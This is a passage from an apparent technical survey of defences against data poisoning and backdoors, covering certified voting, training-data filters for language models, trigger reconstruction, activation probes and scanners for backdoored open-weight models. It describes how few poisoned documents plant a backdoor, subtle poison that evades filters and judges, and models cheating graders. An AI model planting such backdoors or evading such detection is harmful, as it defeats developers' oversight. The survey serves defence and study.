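Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.2, the value Weber and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, and a vote of 90% to 10%, the limit on the right-hand side is about 0.26. That is enough to cover a trigger of size 0.1 in six images. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models would raise the limit only to about 0.5, which is too low to cover turning a single black pixel white, a change of size about 1.7.

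Weber and colleagues tested triggers of size 0.1 on images that had fooled an undefended model. They certified correct answers for about 24% of these images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for 9–16% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than four percentage points. To make training hundreds of models practical, they fine-tuned pretrained models on at most 1% of each image dataset.

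### When the test input carries a trigger

The guarantees from partition voting, bagging and label smoothing cover only changes to the training data, but a defender can still use them on an input that may contain a trigger. If 50 partition models label a horse with a red square "dog" by 33 to 17, then an attack that made seven or fewer changes to the training data can't have caused that answer. The answer may still be wrong, because a network trained on clean data can also react to an added object, as ImageNet networks do to tennis balls. Researchers usually measure certified accuracy on ordinary test images, so the published figures don't measure how often images with triggers would keep their certificates.

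The condition in *RAB* also compares two training sets on the same triggered input, with the same labels in both sets. If one set contains a horse with a red square labelled "dog", the other contains the same horse without the square, still labelled "dog". The certificate therefore covers the trigger but not the wrong label, whereas partition voting covers both.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) offers a joint guarantee, that the answer stays the same when the attacker changes some training examples and also perturbs the test input. One version combines partition voting with noise on the test input. Let p be the winner's share of the votes, s the share of models the attacker can reach, ρ the size of the change to the test input, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. After the attack, the winner still has at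 least

(1 − s) × Φ( Φ⁻¹((p − s)/(1 − s)) − ρ/σ )

of the votes, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The fraction inside describes the attacker's first step, which is to corrupt models that had voted for the winner. Subtracting ρ/σ accounts for the second, the change to the input. With two classes, the prediction is safe if the result exceeds one half. If the winner has 90% of the votes, the attacker reaches 10 of 100 models, and ρ equals σ, the winner keeps 53%. If ρ is 10% larger, the guarantee fails.

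The same framework handles models trained with DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on every training step and adds noise so that no single example can change the model much. This version requires the defender to train many models to estimate the vote. The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10. One MNIST test allowed a change of size 0.2 to the test image, while turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1. A joint certificate of this kind suits faint triggers but does not cover a sticker on a stop sign.

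Sosnin and colleagues distinguish bounded attacks, in which the attacker can change each example only by a limited amount, from unbounded attacks, in which the attacker can use any example. Input smoothing handles bounded attacks and can tolerate tiny changes to many images, while voting handles unbounded attacks and can tolerate a few poisoned images of any kind.

### Looking inside the voters

Partition voting assumes that a single poisoned example can completely corrupt a model, which is very pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of examples. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label flips each model can withstand, then find the set of models an attacker could corrupt with the fewest flips.

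Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3. Under the usual assumption that one flipped label can change a model's vote, two flips can cause a tie. If each model on the winning side needs at least 30 flips to change its vote, a tie takes at least 60. On CIFAR-10, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips, at the median, than 1,000 models certified under the usual assumption. Each of the ten models also trains on a tenth of the data instead of a thousandth, which hurts accuracy much less.

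The exact calculation covers only label flips in infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that behaves like a simpler kind of model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can also handle real networks by using the ranges of possible weights from Sosnin and colleagues' *Abstract Gradient Training*, but they note that within a few training steps those ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

### Language models

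Language models are the largest systems researchers have applied these certificates to. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects all later ones. A certificate for the tenth token is therefore useless if an attacker can change the third. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition voting to language models by having models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each token.

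They also distinguish two guarantees, stability (the attacker cannot change the text at all) and validity (the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful text). Suppose 50 models vote on the next word, with 20 votes for "approve", 18 for "accept", 10 for "grant" and 2 for "delete". Changing two votes is enough to make "accept" win, so the output is barely stable. To make "delete" win, the attacker has to change 12 votes, taking them from both leaders until "delete" passes them. If the other three words are equally harmless, the threshold that matters is the 12 votes needed for "delete".

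Ghitu and Wicker certified that an AI agent's tool calls, such as an instruction to transfer money, would remain valid if up to 0.5% of the training set were changed. For models trained on people's preferences between answers, they certified that the first eight tokens would not change. Voting also helped beyond what they could prove, cutting the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. As in the image case, the certificate applies to the prompt as it stands, including any trigger.

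These guarantees cover the data used to adapt a model after its initial training. Generating text with the whole group of models is slow, and retraining only part of each model speeds it up but weakens the guarantees. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) covers a still smaller part of training, the handful of examples used to teach a large pretrained model a new task. With three of those examples poisoned, its method certified 96% of predictions on one image benchmark, compared with about 60% for partition voting. Neither method protects against poison in the original web-scale training data.

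In principle, scale could favour the defender. With twice as much data, a defender can train twice as many models on parts of the same size, which roughly doubles the number of changes to the training data that a given majority vote can withstand. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. But the defender would have to replace one large model with many weaker ones, and developers of leading language models have no obvious reason to do that.

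### An average or a single answer

A voting certificate applies to a single prediction, works with any kind of model and is computed from the possibly poisoned data itself, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average loss for one clean dataset and one filter. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) explains that such a guarantee covers only whether poisoning could have changed an answer, so a certified answer may still be wrong, but it would also have been wrong without the poisoning. He suggests using the guarantee for decisions such as loans or parole, where each person has an interest in knowing that nobody tampered with their case.

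Partition voting tolerated much less poison than the 30% that Steinhardt and colleagues' bound allowed for handwritten 1s and 7s. The 509 changes it tolerated on MNIST are 0.8% of the clean training set, and the 9 on CIFAR-10 are 0.02%. The difference is smaller when the attacker can only flip labels. On the same 1s and 7s, a special version of Levine and Feizi's method certified 95.5% of the test images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels.

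A defender can turn certificates for single predictions into a bound on overall accuracy by counting the test inputs that have one. Suya and colleagues note that this bound is loose because it assumes the attacker can poison the data differently for each test input. A real attacker has to choose one set of changes for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, account for this by computing the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned dataset can change.

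## How data filters perform on language-model training sets

Developers are unlikely to replace one large language model with a group of weaker models that vote, so they usually have to rely on filtering to defend against poisoned text. Filtering before training also saves the cost of training a poisoned model. But researchers designed most of the detectors described so far for labelled photographs, and text differs from photographs in ways that affect nearly all of these detectors.

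### What changes with text

Spectral signatures and activation clustering examine one class at a time, but the web text used to pretrain a language model has no classes, and neither do most of the prompts and answers used to fine-tune it. A defender can treat the whole dataset as one class, but then the difference between a recipe and a computer program may contribute far more variance than a trigger does. Sorting the text by source or topic would reduce this variation within each group. If the attacker had put all the poison in one source or topic, sorting would also raise the poisoned share of that group, but an attacker who knew about the sorting could spread the poison across groups.

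The same detectors work best on representations from a network that has trained on the poison. For a large language model, this means one training run to clean the data and another to use it. Taking representations from an existing model that was not trained on the poison uses less compute, but that model's training has not enlarged the spectral signature. Saha and colleagues' test on photographs, in which the spectral filter mostly did worse than chance, had the same drawback.

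### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Poison can also be far rarer in text than in any of the image datasets. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens for the largest.

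The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Larger models may also be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compares 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible, learning harmful behaviour from very little exposure.

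These numbers are discouraging for any method that works only when poison makes up a visible share of the data. If ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest training set holds about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 is poisoned. Tran and colleagues' condition for spectral filtering would require the poisoned and clean means to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. That condition is stricter than necessary, but even poison 10 standard deviations from the clean mean would add less than 0.02% to the variance in the direction of the poison. The theorem behind robust whitening holds for a much smaller gap, but the number of samples it requires grows with d²/ε³, which for ten dimensions comes to more than 10¹⁹ documents.

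A filter that scores each document separately doesn't need poisoned documents to make up a noticeable share of the training set. But in a set of about 150 million documents, a 1% false positive rate would mean flagging about 1.5 million clean ones, too many for anyone to read.

If the developer deletes everything flagged without reading it, the fixed number of poisoned documents helps the developer. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few to plant this backdoor. The attacker could add more, but would need 25,000 poisoned documents for 250 to get past a filter that catches 99%. A filter with a high true positive rate can therefore greatly increase the number of poisoned documents an attack needs, even if nearly everything the filter deletes is clean.

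Souly and colleagues did not test filters, but a check for unnatural text would probably catch their poisoned documents, each of which contained hundreds of random tokens. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, and found a similar dependence on the number of examples for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor from initial training would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

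### Poison that filters catch

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested filters for fine-tuning data on both conspicuous and subtle poison. One filter counts words. For each word w, it computes

ratio(w) = (frequency of w in the suspect data) / (frequency of w in reference data + a small constant)

and deletes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. The constant prevents division by zero when a word never occurs in the reference data. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would flag at most 5% of a dataset they believed to be clean.

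The other main filter uses a language model as a judge. The judge reads up to 1,000 examples, describes anything suspicious they have in common, and then decides whether each example in the dataset fits the description.

Both filters also had an informed version, which assumed the defender knew far more than anyone would in practice. The informed word filter used a clean counterpart of the poisoned dataset as its reference. The informed judge received a full description of the attack, including its target.

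The table gives the percentage of poisoned and clean examples that each filter flagged in datasets based on earlier attacks.

| Poisoned dataset | Version | Word filter: poisoned | Word filter: clean | Judge: poisoned | Judge: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word "BadMagick" | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6 |
| Facts that induce a Hitler persona | Informed | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.07 |
| Israeli dishes | Informed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
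| Coded quiz answers (two datasets) | Informed | – | – | 100 | 0 |

The first row is the most encouraging for an ordinary defender. "BadMagick" is not a normal word, so its ratio is very high, and the word filter found every example containing it without knowing anything about the attack. The filter needs no trained model and uses little enough compute to run on very large datasets. The judge also found every poisoned example. The clean examples it flagged lacked the trigger but showed other undesirable behaviour, so a developer might want to remove them too.

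The results with an informed judge are harder to apply. In the coded datasets, the choice of wording or the name of a flower revealed the answer to a multiple-choice question. The judge was the larger model GPT-5, and it had the codebook. The clean examples were plain multiple-choice questions in a different format, so GPT-5 could have separated poisoned from clean examples by format alone. Still, the Israeli-dishes result shows that a judge can recognise poison that contains no unusually frequent word.

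Other methods have also worked well on text when the defender had something specific to look for. The best influence methods found nearly all the poisoned examples in some fine-tuning sets by starting from a bad answer. On code, Improta's check for known security flaws outperformed the spectral filter.

### Poison that filters miss

The subtle datasets in Draganov and colleagues' main tests consisted of short answers to everyday requests. For example, a request to explain what an API is had the answer "A software intermediary." Models fine-tuned on these answers nevertheless favoured one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers measured this with 50 variants of a request to name a favourite religion, president, leader or country. Across 32 training runs without a defence, the models named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with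 0.25% after training on clean data.

The ordinary word filter flagged 4.1–5.1% of these examples and the informed word filter 4.3–5.4%. The ordinary judge flagged 0.1–1.2% and the informed judge 1.4–5.8%. On a clean dataset of the same kind, the ordinary word filter flagged 3.6% of the examples and the ordinary judge 7.8%, so neither showed much sign of distinguishing poison from clean data. The word filter mostly responded to features such as code formatting. In rare cases, the informed judge found a plausible clue, such as "bin liners" in the pro-UK dataset.

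The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The baseline is deleting a random 10% of the examples. Isolation forest is a general outlier detector that splits the data at random and scores each point by how few splits it takes to isolate it.

| Treatment of the data | Reagan | UK | Catholicism | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 78% | 36% | 66% | 59% |
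| Word filter, informed | 84% | 34% | 68% | 57% |
| Judge, informed | 68% | 32% | 46% | 55% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 30% | 56% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 36% | 72% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 36% | 56% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 32% | 50% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 36% | 34% | 0% |
| Rewriting every answer | 24% | 52% | 32% | 22% |

Each cell comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so a ten-point difference between two cells means little. Most of the filters did no better than random deletion. Having another language model rewrite every answer helped most overall, reducing the average rate across four student models and all four targets to 36%, compared with 56% after random deletion.

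The poison worked better for some targets than others, so an attacker could not count on steering a model towards any target they chose. In a separate test with 30 public figures and smaller datasets, only six of the figures rose by more than 25 percentage points on the largest of three Gemma models.

### Testing outlier detectors without a clean majority

The four detectors that use representations all look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest. Every example in the datasets used for these results was poisoned, so whatever the detectors removed, the remaining data was still entirely poisoned. Activation clustering could only separate poisoned examples from other poisoned examples, and SPECTRE had no clean examples for estimating the covariance of clean data.

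The detectors' failure is therefore almost no evidence about whether they could find the same poison among mostly clean data. Draganov and colleagues also took the representations from a ready-made model for comparing sentences, which had not been trained on the poison. This put the detectors at a further disadvantage, although a defender on a budget would probably use them the same way.

The tests of the word filter and the judge are more informative, because neither needs most of the data to be clean. The informed word filter compared the poison with a clean version of the same dataset and still found nothing useful, which is good evidence that single-word frequencies don't reveal this poison. The judge was given a description of the attack and considered each example separately. Its detection rate was low partly because the researchers had selected the poison to get past a judge of this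 kind. The judge was also a small model, GPT-5.1-mini, so a more capable one might find more. The researchers didn't formally test whether people could spot the pattern.

The classifier had the greatest advantage because it trained on real examples of the poison for all four targets. It sorted examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right 30–40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the Stalin examples best, and deleting the ones it recognised stopped that attack completely, even though all the remaining examples were also poisoned. So a filter could succeed in this design by removing the examples that mattered most.

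The classifier's results also suggest that the poison leaves a weak statistical signal. A classifier that is only slightly better than chance is a poor way to choose which examples to delete, but its predictions over thousands of examples could together provide strong evidence that the dataset is poisoned. To train such a classifier, a defender would need samples of similar poison. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking the dataset's whole distribution and keeping records of where the data came from.

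A dataset with a clean majority would be a fairer test for outlier detectors, but the attack might be weaker. In smaller experiments, the effect of the poisoned examples depended on their share of the dataset rather than their number. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. So an attacker who could contribute only a few percent of the data might achieve little.

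Draganov and colleagues built one dataset that mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones. Models trained on it favoured Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan, which makes the behaviour a backdoor. Neither the informed judge nor rewriting the answers stopped it. The researchers do not report results for the representation-based detectors on this dataset, but a half-poisoned set would be hard for some of these detectors, as it was in Tamang's tests on images.

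### Auditing the models after training

Since the filters had failed, Draganov and colleagues checked whether three kinds of audit would reveal the poisoning in the finished models. The first used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model over several turns and another judges the conversation. In the second, a prefill audit, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model continue. In the third, the auditor asks the model directly about its favourite things and its loyalties.

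Direct questions worked best on the models that favoured Reagan unconditionally. A judge concluded that something was wrong in every evaluation of all four models, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned one, but it identified the problem as steered sentiment in only 0–60% of cases, depending on the model, and mentioned Reagan in only 0–40%. With its default instructions, Petri scored the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for how much attention they needed, and the unpoisoned model 6.4.

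The only comparison model was a version of Gemma-3, so the figures for the GPT-4.1 and OLMo models have no matching baseline. For Gemma-3, the difference was still large, at 100% against 30%. A developer who asked these questions would have good reason to recheck the training data, but would not know which examples to remove.

The audits did much worse on the backdoored models. Direct questions raised suspicion in at most 20% of evaluations for three models and 80% for Gemma-3, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. They never led the judge to identify a backdoor or mention Reagan or Catholicism. This is unsurprising, since the models' preference was conditional on a mention of Reagan and the fixed questions did not contain one.

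### Poison as a small minority

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested detectors on mostly clean data containing a small amount of poison, which is the more usual situation. Their attacker contributes examples to a crowdsourced fine-tuning set so that the finished model will reveal questions other people contributed. The filtering problem is the same as for backdoors and availability attacks, though this attack is neither. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems, so about 2% of the data was poisoned.

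Furukawa and Oprea tried three detectors designed to find unusual text. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and flags whatever fits them badly. DATE trains a model on tasks built from the text itself, and SIK compares examples using a simplified form of their representations. After removing duplicates, they ran each detector on the prompts alone, the answers alone, and the two together, flagging the most unusual 2%. Five of the nine combinations found no poison.

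CVDD did best when it examined only the answers. It found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Random flagging would score about 2% on both measures. Furukawa and Oprea regard this as a failure because CVDD missed most of the poison, but it would be quite useful to a defender who reviews flagged examples by hand. The reported figures imply a list of about 100 answers, nearly 40 of them poisoned, which might be enough for the defender to notice the pattern and search for the rest.

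Automatically deleting the examples that CVDD flagged would probably not have stopped the attack, because CVDD missed about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples and 50 were enough for the attack to work. With 50 poisoned examples, the attacker recovered 8.8% of the other contributors' questions nearly word for word from a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 8.4% with 100 poisoned examples and 2.4% with none.

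The language-model judge rated each prompt and answer for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities. It flagged only 4% of the poisoned examples, and fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The poisoned examples were harmless mathematics problems, so a filter for objectionable content was unlikely to catch them.

Removing duplicates may have discarded the best evidence of poisoning, the repetition of prompts. DATE found 40% of the distinct poisoned prompts, but only 2% of the prompts it flagged were poisoned. Since it flagged about 100 prompts, those rates imply that it found two of five such prompts. The 100 poisoned examples therefore seem to have shared only about five prompts, and counting repeated prompts might have exposed them. An attacker could avoid this by varying the wording, but checking for repeats would be worthwhile before running a more elaborate detector.

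Filters that look for harmful content can miss poisoned training data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data even with moderation systems in place. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

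### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean examples can make a poisoned dataset more dangerous, but all these filters are based on the assumption that the danger lies in the poisoned examples and that clean data at worst leaves it unchanged. Clarke and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a model answer in German. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the model never answered in German when the data was all clean or all poisoned. The backdoor was strongest when 30% of the data was poisoned, and then it worked on 59% of prompts containing the trigger.

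The effect also appeared when the poisoned examples, instead of number lists, showed an assistant cheating on the tests used to grade its work, under standing instructions that told it only to pass the grading. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples alone raised its rate of misaligned answers to general questions under those instructions from 4.3% to 6.7%. When the poisoned examples made up a fifth of the training set and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate hardly changed under ordinary instructions.

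A developer who tested a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. Mixing the batch with the data that will accompany it in training would make the test more realistic. The choice of clean data matters, because clean examples of the same kind as the poison had the strongest effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor disappeared.

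The share of poisoned examples in a text training set is a poor guide to risk. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share hardly did. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the share mattered more than the number, and in Clarke and colleagues', a smaller share could be more dangerous than a larger one. The experiments differ in what the model had to learn, and none provides a rule for predicting which pattern a new attack will follow.

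Partial filtering can still help against this last kind of poison, because the attack needs a minimum number of examples. With 100,000 clean number lists, the 8-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor only when there were at least about 500 poisoned lists. A filter that left well under 500 should prevent the backdoor.

Developers may also be able to remove the trigger without finding the poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the users' names from every prompt, poisoned and clean, the model stopped answering in German in all nine versions of the experiment, including some where the backdoor had worked more than 90% of the time. They knew that the trigger was a name, which a real defender would not know. They suggest that developers who combine data from several sources could instead remove or standardise features that mark each example's source, such as templates and tags,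 but they have not yet tested this.

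## How this differs from inspecting the trained model

A data filter gives the defender a list of suspicious examples. Inspecting a trained model gives a judgment about whether it has a backdoor, or a guess at the trigger, but not a list of examples to delete. The two results can differ and both be correct. For example, Tran and colleagues' filter left some poisoned images in the training set, but too few to plant a working backdoor.

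Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE use a network's activations only to judge training examples, although reading activations can make them look like model inspection. The defender can discard the network afterwards. Chen and colleagues' activation clustering cannot run without the training set. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) puts activation clustering and model inspection under the same heading, but notes that model inspection does not require the poisoned data. Sphere and slab filters need a trained network only when one supplies the features, as it did for the Dogfish photographs.

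### Reconstructing a trigger

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues try to recover a backdoor's trigger from the trained model. Making a network classify every picture as "dog" usually takes large changes to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor for "dog". For each label, the defender therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to clean images of other classes.

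A patch consists of a set of colours Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying it to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ,

so the patch replaces a pixel completely where m is 1 and leaves it alone where m is 0. The search minimises

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ × (the sum of the mask values)

over a set of clean images, where f is the network. The first term is small when the network gives the altered images the label y, and the second penalises large patches. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

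The defender then checks whether one label has an unusually small patch. The anomaly index is the distance of a patch's size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. Suppose the median patch covers 80 pixels, the median absolute deviation is 10, and the patch for "dog" covers 15. The index for "dog" is then 65/14.8, or about 4.4. Wang and colleagues flag any small patch with an index above 2.

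All six backdoored image classifiers tested had an index above 3, while their clean versions stayed below 2. In a traffic-sign model, the reconstructed patch was in the right place and measured 14.7 pixels, compared with 16 for the real trigger. In two face-recognition models that other researchers had backdoored by tuning the trigger to particular neurons, the patches appeared in the wrong place and were less than a fifth the size of the real triggers. These patches still set off the backdoor, so a reconstructed trigger may work without being the one the attacker chose. The method also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a model that recognised 1,283 people.

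A defender who has reconstructed a working trigger can repair the model without finding the poisoned examples, but needs clean data to do it. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample, usually a tenth of the original training data, and pasted the reconstructed trigger onto a fifth of it, keeping the correct labels. One pass of training on this sample cut the attack success rate from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Training on clean images without the trigger left the success rate above 93% in four of the six.

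The method depends on the trigger being small and the backdoor being unusual. For traffic signs, it failed when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoor. With that many backdoors, small patches are no longer outliers, though the reconstructed patches were still correct and a person looking at them might have noticed. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that a search for a fixed pattern misses triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) note that if the poison targets a few particular inputs, as in the targeted attacks described earlier, the model has no trigger to reconstruct.

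### Classifiers trained on activations

A defender can also watch a model's activations while it runs. To build a linear probe, the defender records activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and finds a direction that separates them. The probe then scores each new input by how far its activations lie along that direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes have detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when backdoored language models were about to misbehave. This means that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Even probes built from generic contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger reached this AUROC.

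Like any run-time check, a probe can detect a backdoor only once somebody uses the trigger, so a lack of alerts is poor evidence that a model is clean.

The defender also has to choose the right contrast. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognise languages kept classifying the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so a monitor that checked those layers for French would have missed the switch.

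A detector that works may still not show how to repair the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar language-switching backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the behaviour, and stopping the model from switching languages required suppressing other features. The trigger was also known from the start, which made the useful features much easier to find.

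### Finding backdoors in open-weight language models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight language model, but its training data usually stay private. Trying every possible trigger on the model is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Their scanner needs only the model files and works in four steps:

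1. Give the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put short sequences from those strings in front of ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that behave most like triggers. With a real trigger, the model tends to pay little attention to it while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from the usual answer.
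4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers drastically across many prompts.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. One of those five triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner missed backdoors when the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not make the final ten.

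Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 20%, which would be a serious problem for a public repository with thousands of models. The last step used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so a defender would need a suitable score for any other kind of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train the model not to respond to phrases that nearly match the trigger.

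Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own. They therefore train a second, publicly available model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour, but nothing in these prompts would teach it the backdoor. A prompt is suspicious if the two models' activations on it still differ greatly after this training.

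One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that set off this backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that almost set it off scored 3.7 above. The defender reads the highest-scoring prompts in a large collection and looks for a common theme. On a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 for eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. These scores are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers made sure that the collection included some topics close to the triggers. They also tested an attacker who knew about the method and trained the suspect model to resemble the clean one, but this weakened the backdoor too.

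The largest test is Hughes, Xing and colleagues' *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that used gradients to search for the planted trigger never found it. They instead found other strings that made the model comply with harmful requests.

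A simple look-up did much better, though no method found every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger belonged. The result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, but the defender still has to find it first.

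Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the model. A statistic computed from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. In eight models trained to defeat the statistic, the trigger token no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in some individual part of the weights. Triggers defined by meaning rather than particular words are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who knew what the backdoor did, could reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal workings for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

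### What each approach needs and returns

| Approach | What the defender needs | Result | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere and slab filters | The training data as numerical features | A list of suspicious examples | Delete them, then train |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | The training data and a network trained on it | A list of suspicious examples | Delete or relabel them, then retrain |
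| Reconstructing an image trigger | The model and some clean images | A suspect label and a working trigger | Train the model to ignore the trigger |
| Activation classifier | The model's activations and contrasting prompts | A warning about one input | Block the answer |
| Extracting memorised poison | The model files | A verdict and possible triggers | Reject the model, or look for the trigger in the data |
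| Comparison with a second model | Both models and ordinary prompts | A ranking of suspicious prompts | Investigate further |

### Data from outsiders

A developer who collects data from strangers and trains the model can use every approach in the table. Filtering the data before training can prevent the damage, and it can also work against availability attacks, which have no trigger for a model scanner to find.

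Inspecting the trained model can help a developer find some of the poisoned examples that the filter missed. If the inspection recovers a trigger phrase, the developer can search the training data for it, delete the matching examples and find out who supplied them. The search should produce few false positives, since a string such as "BadMagick" will rarely occur in clean text. It would not help if the recovered phrase activates the backdoor but differs from the real trigger.

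### A downloaded model without its data

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training examples to filter. Cleaning their own fine-tuning data protects against new poisoned examples but doesn't remove a backdoor the model already has. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious code hidden in the model's files. An ordinary malware scanner may find the code but not the backdoor, because the backdoor is part of what the model has learned.

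If inspection suggests that a model has a backdoor, the safest response is to use another model. Further training is less dependable. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, found that ordinary safety training did not remove backdoors from language models and that training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions one of the more specialised repairs, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

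### Poison that looks normal one example at a time

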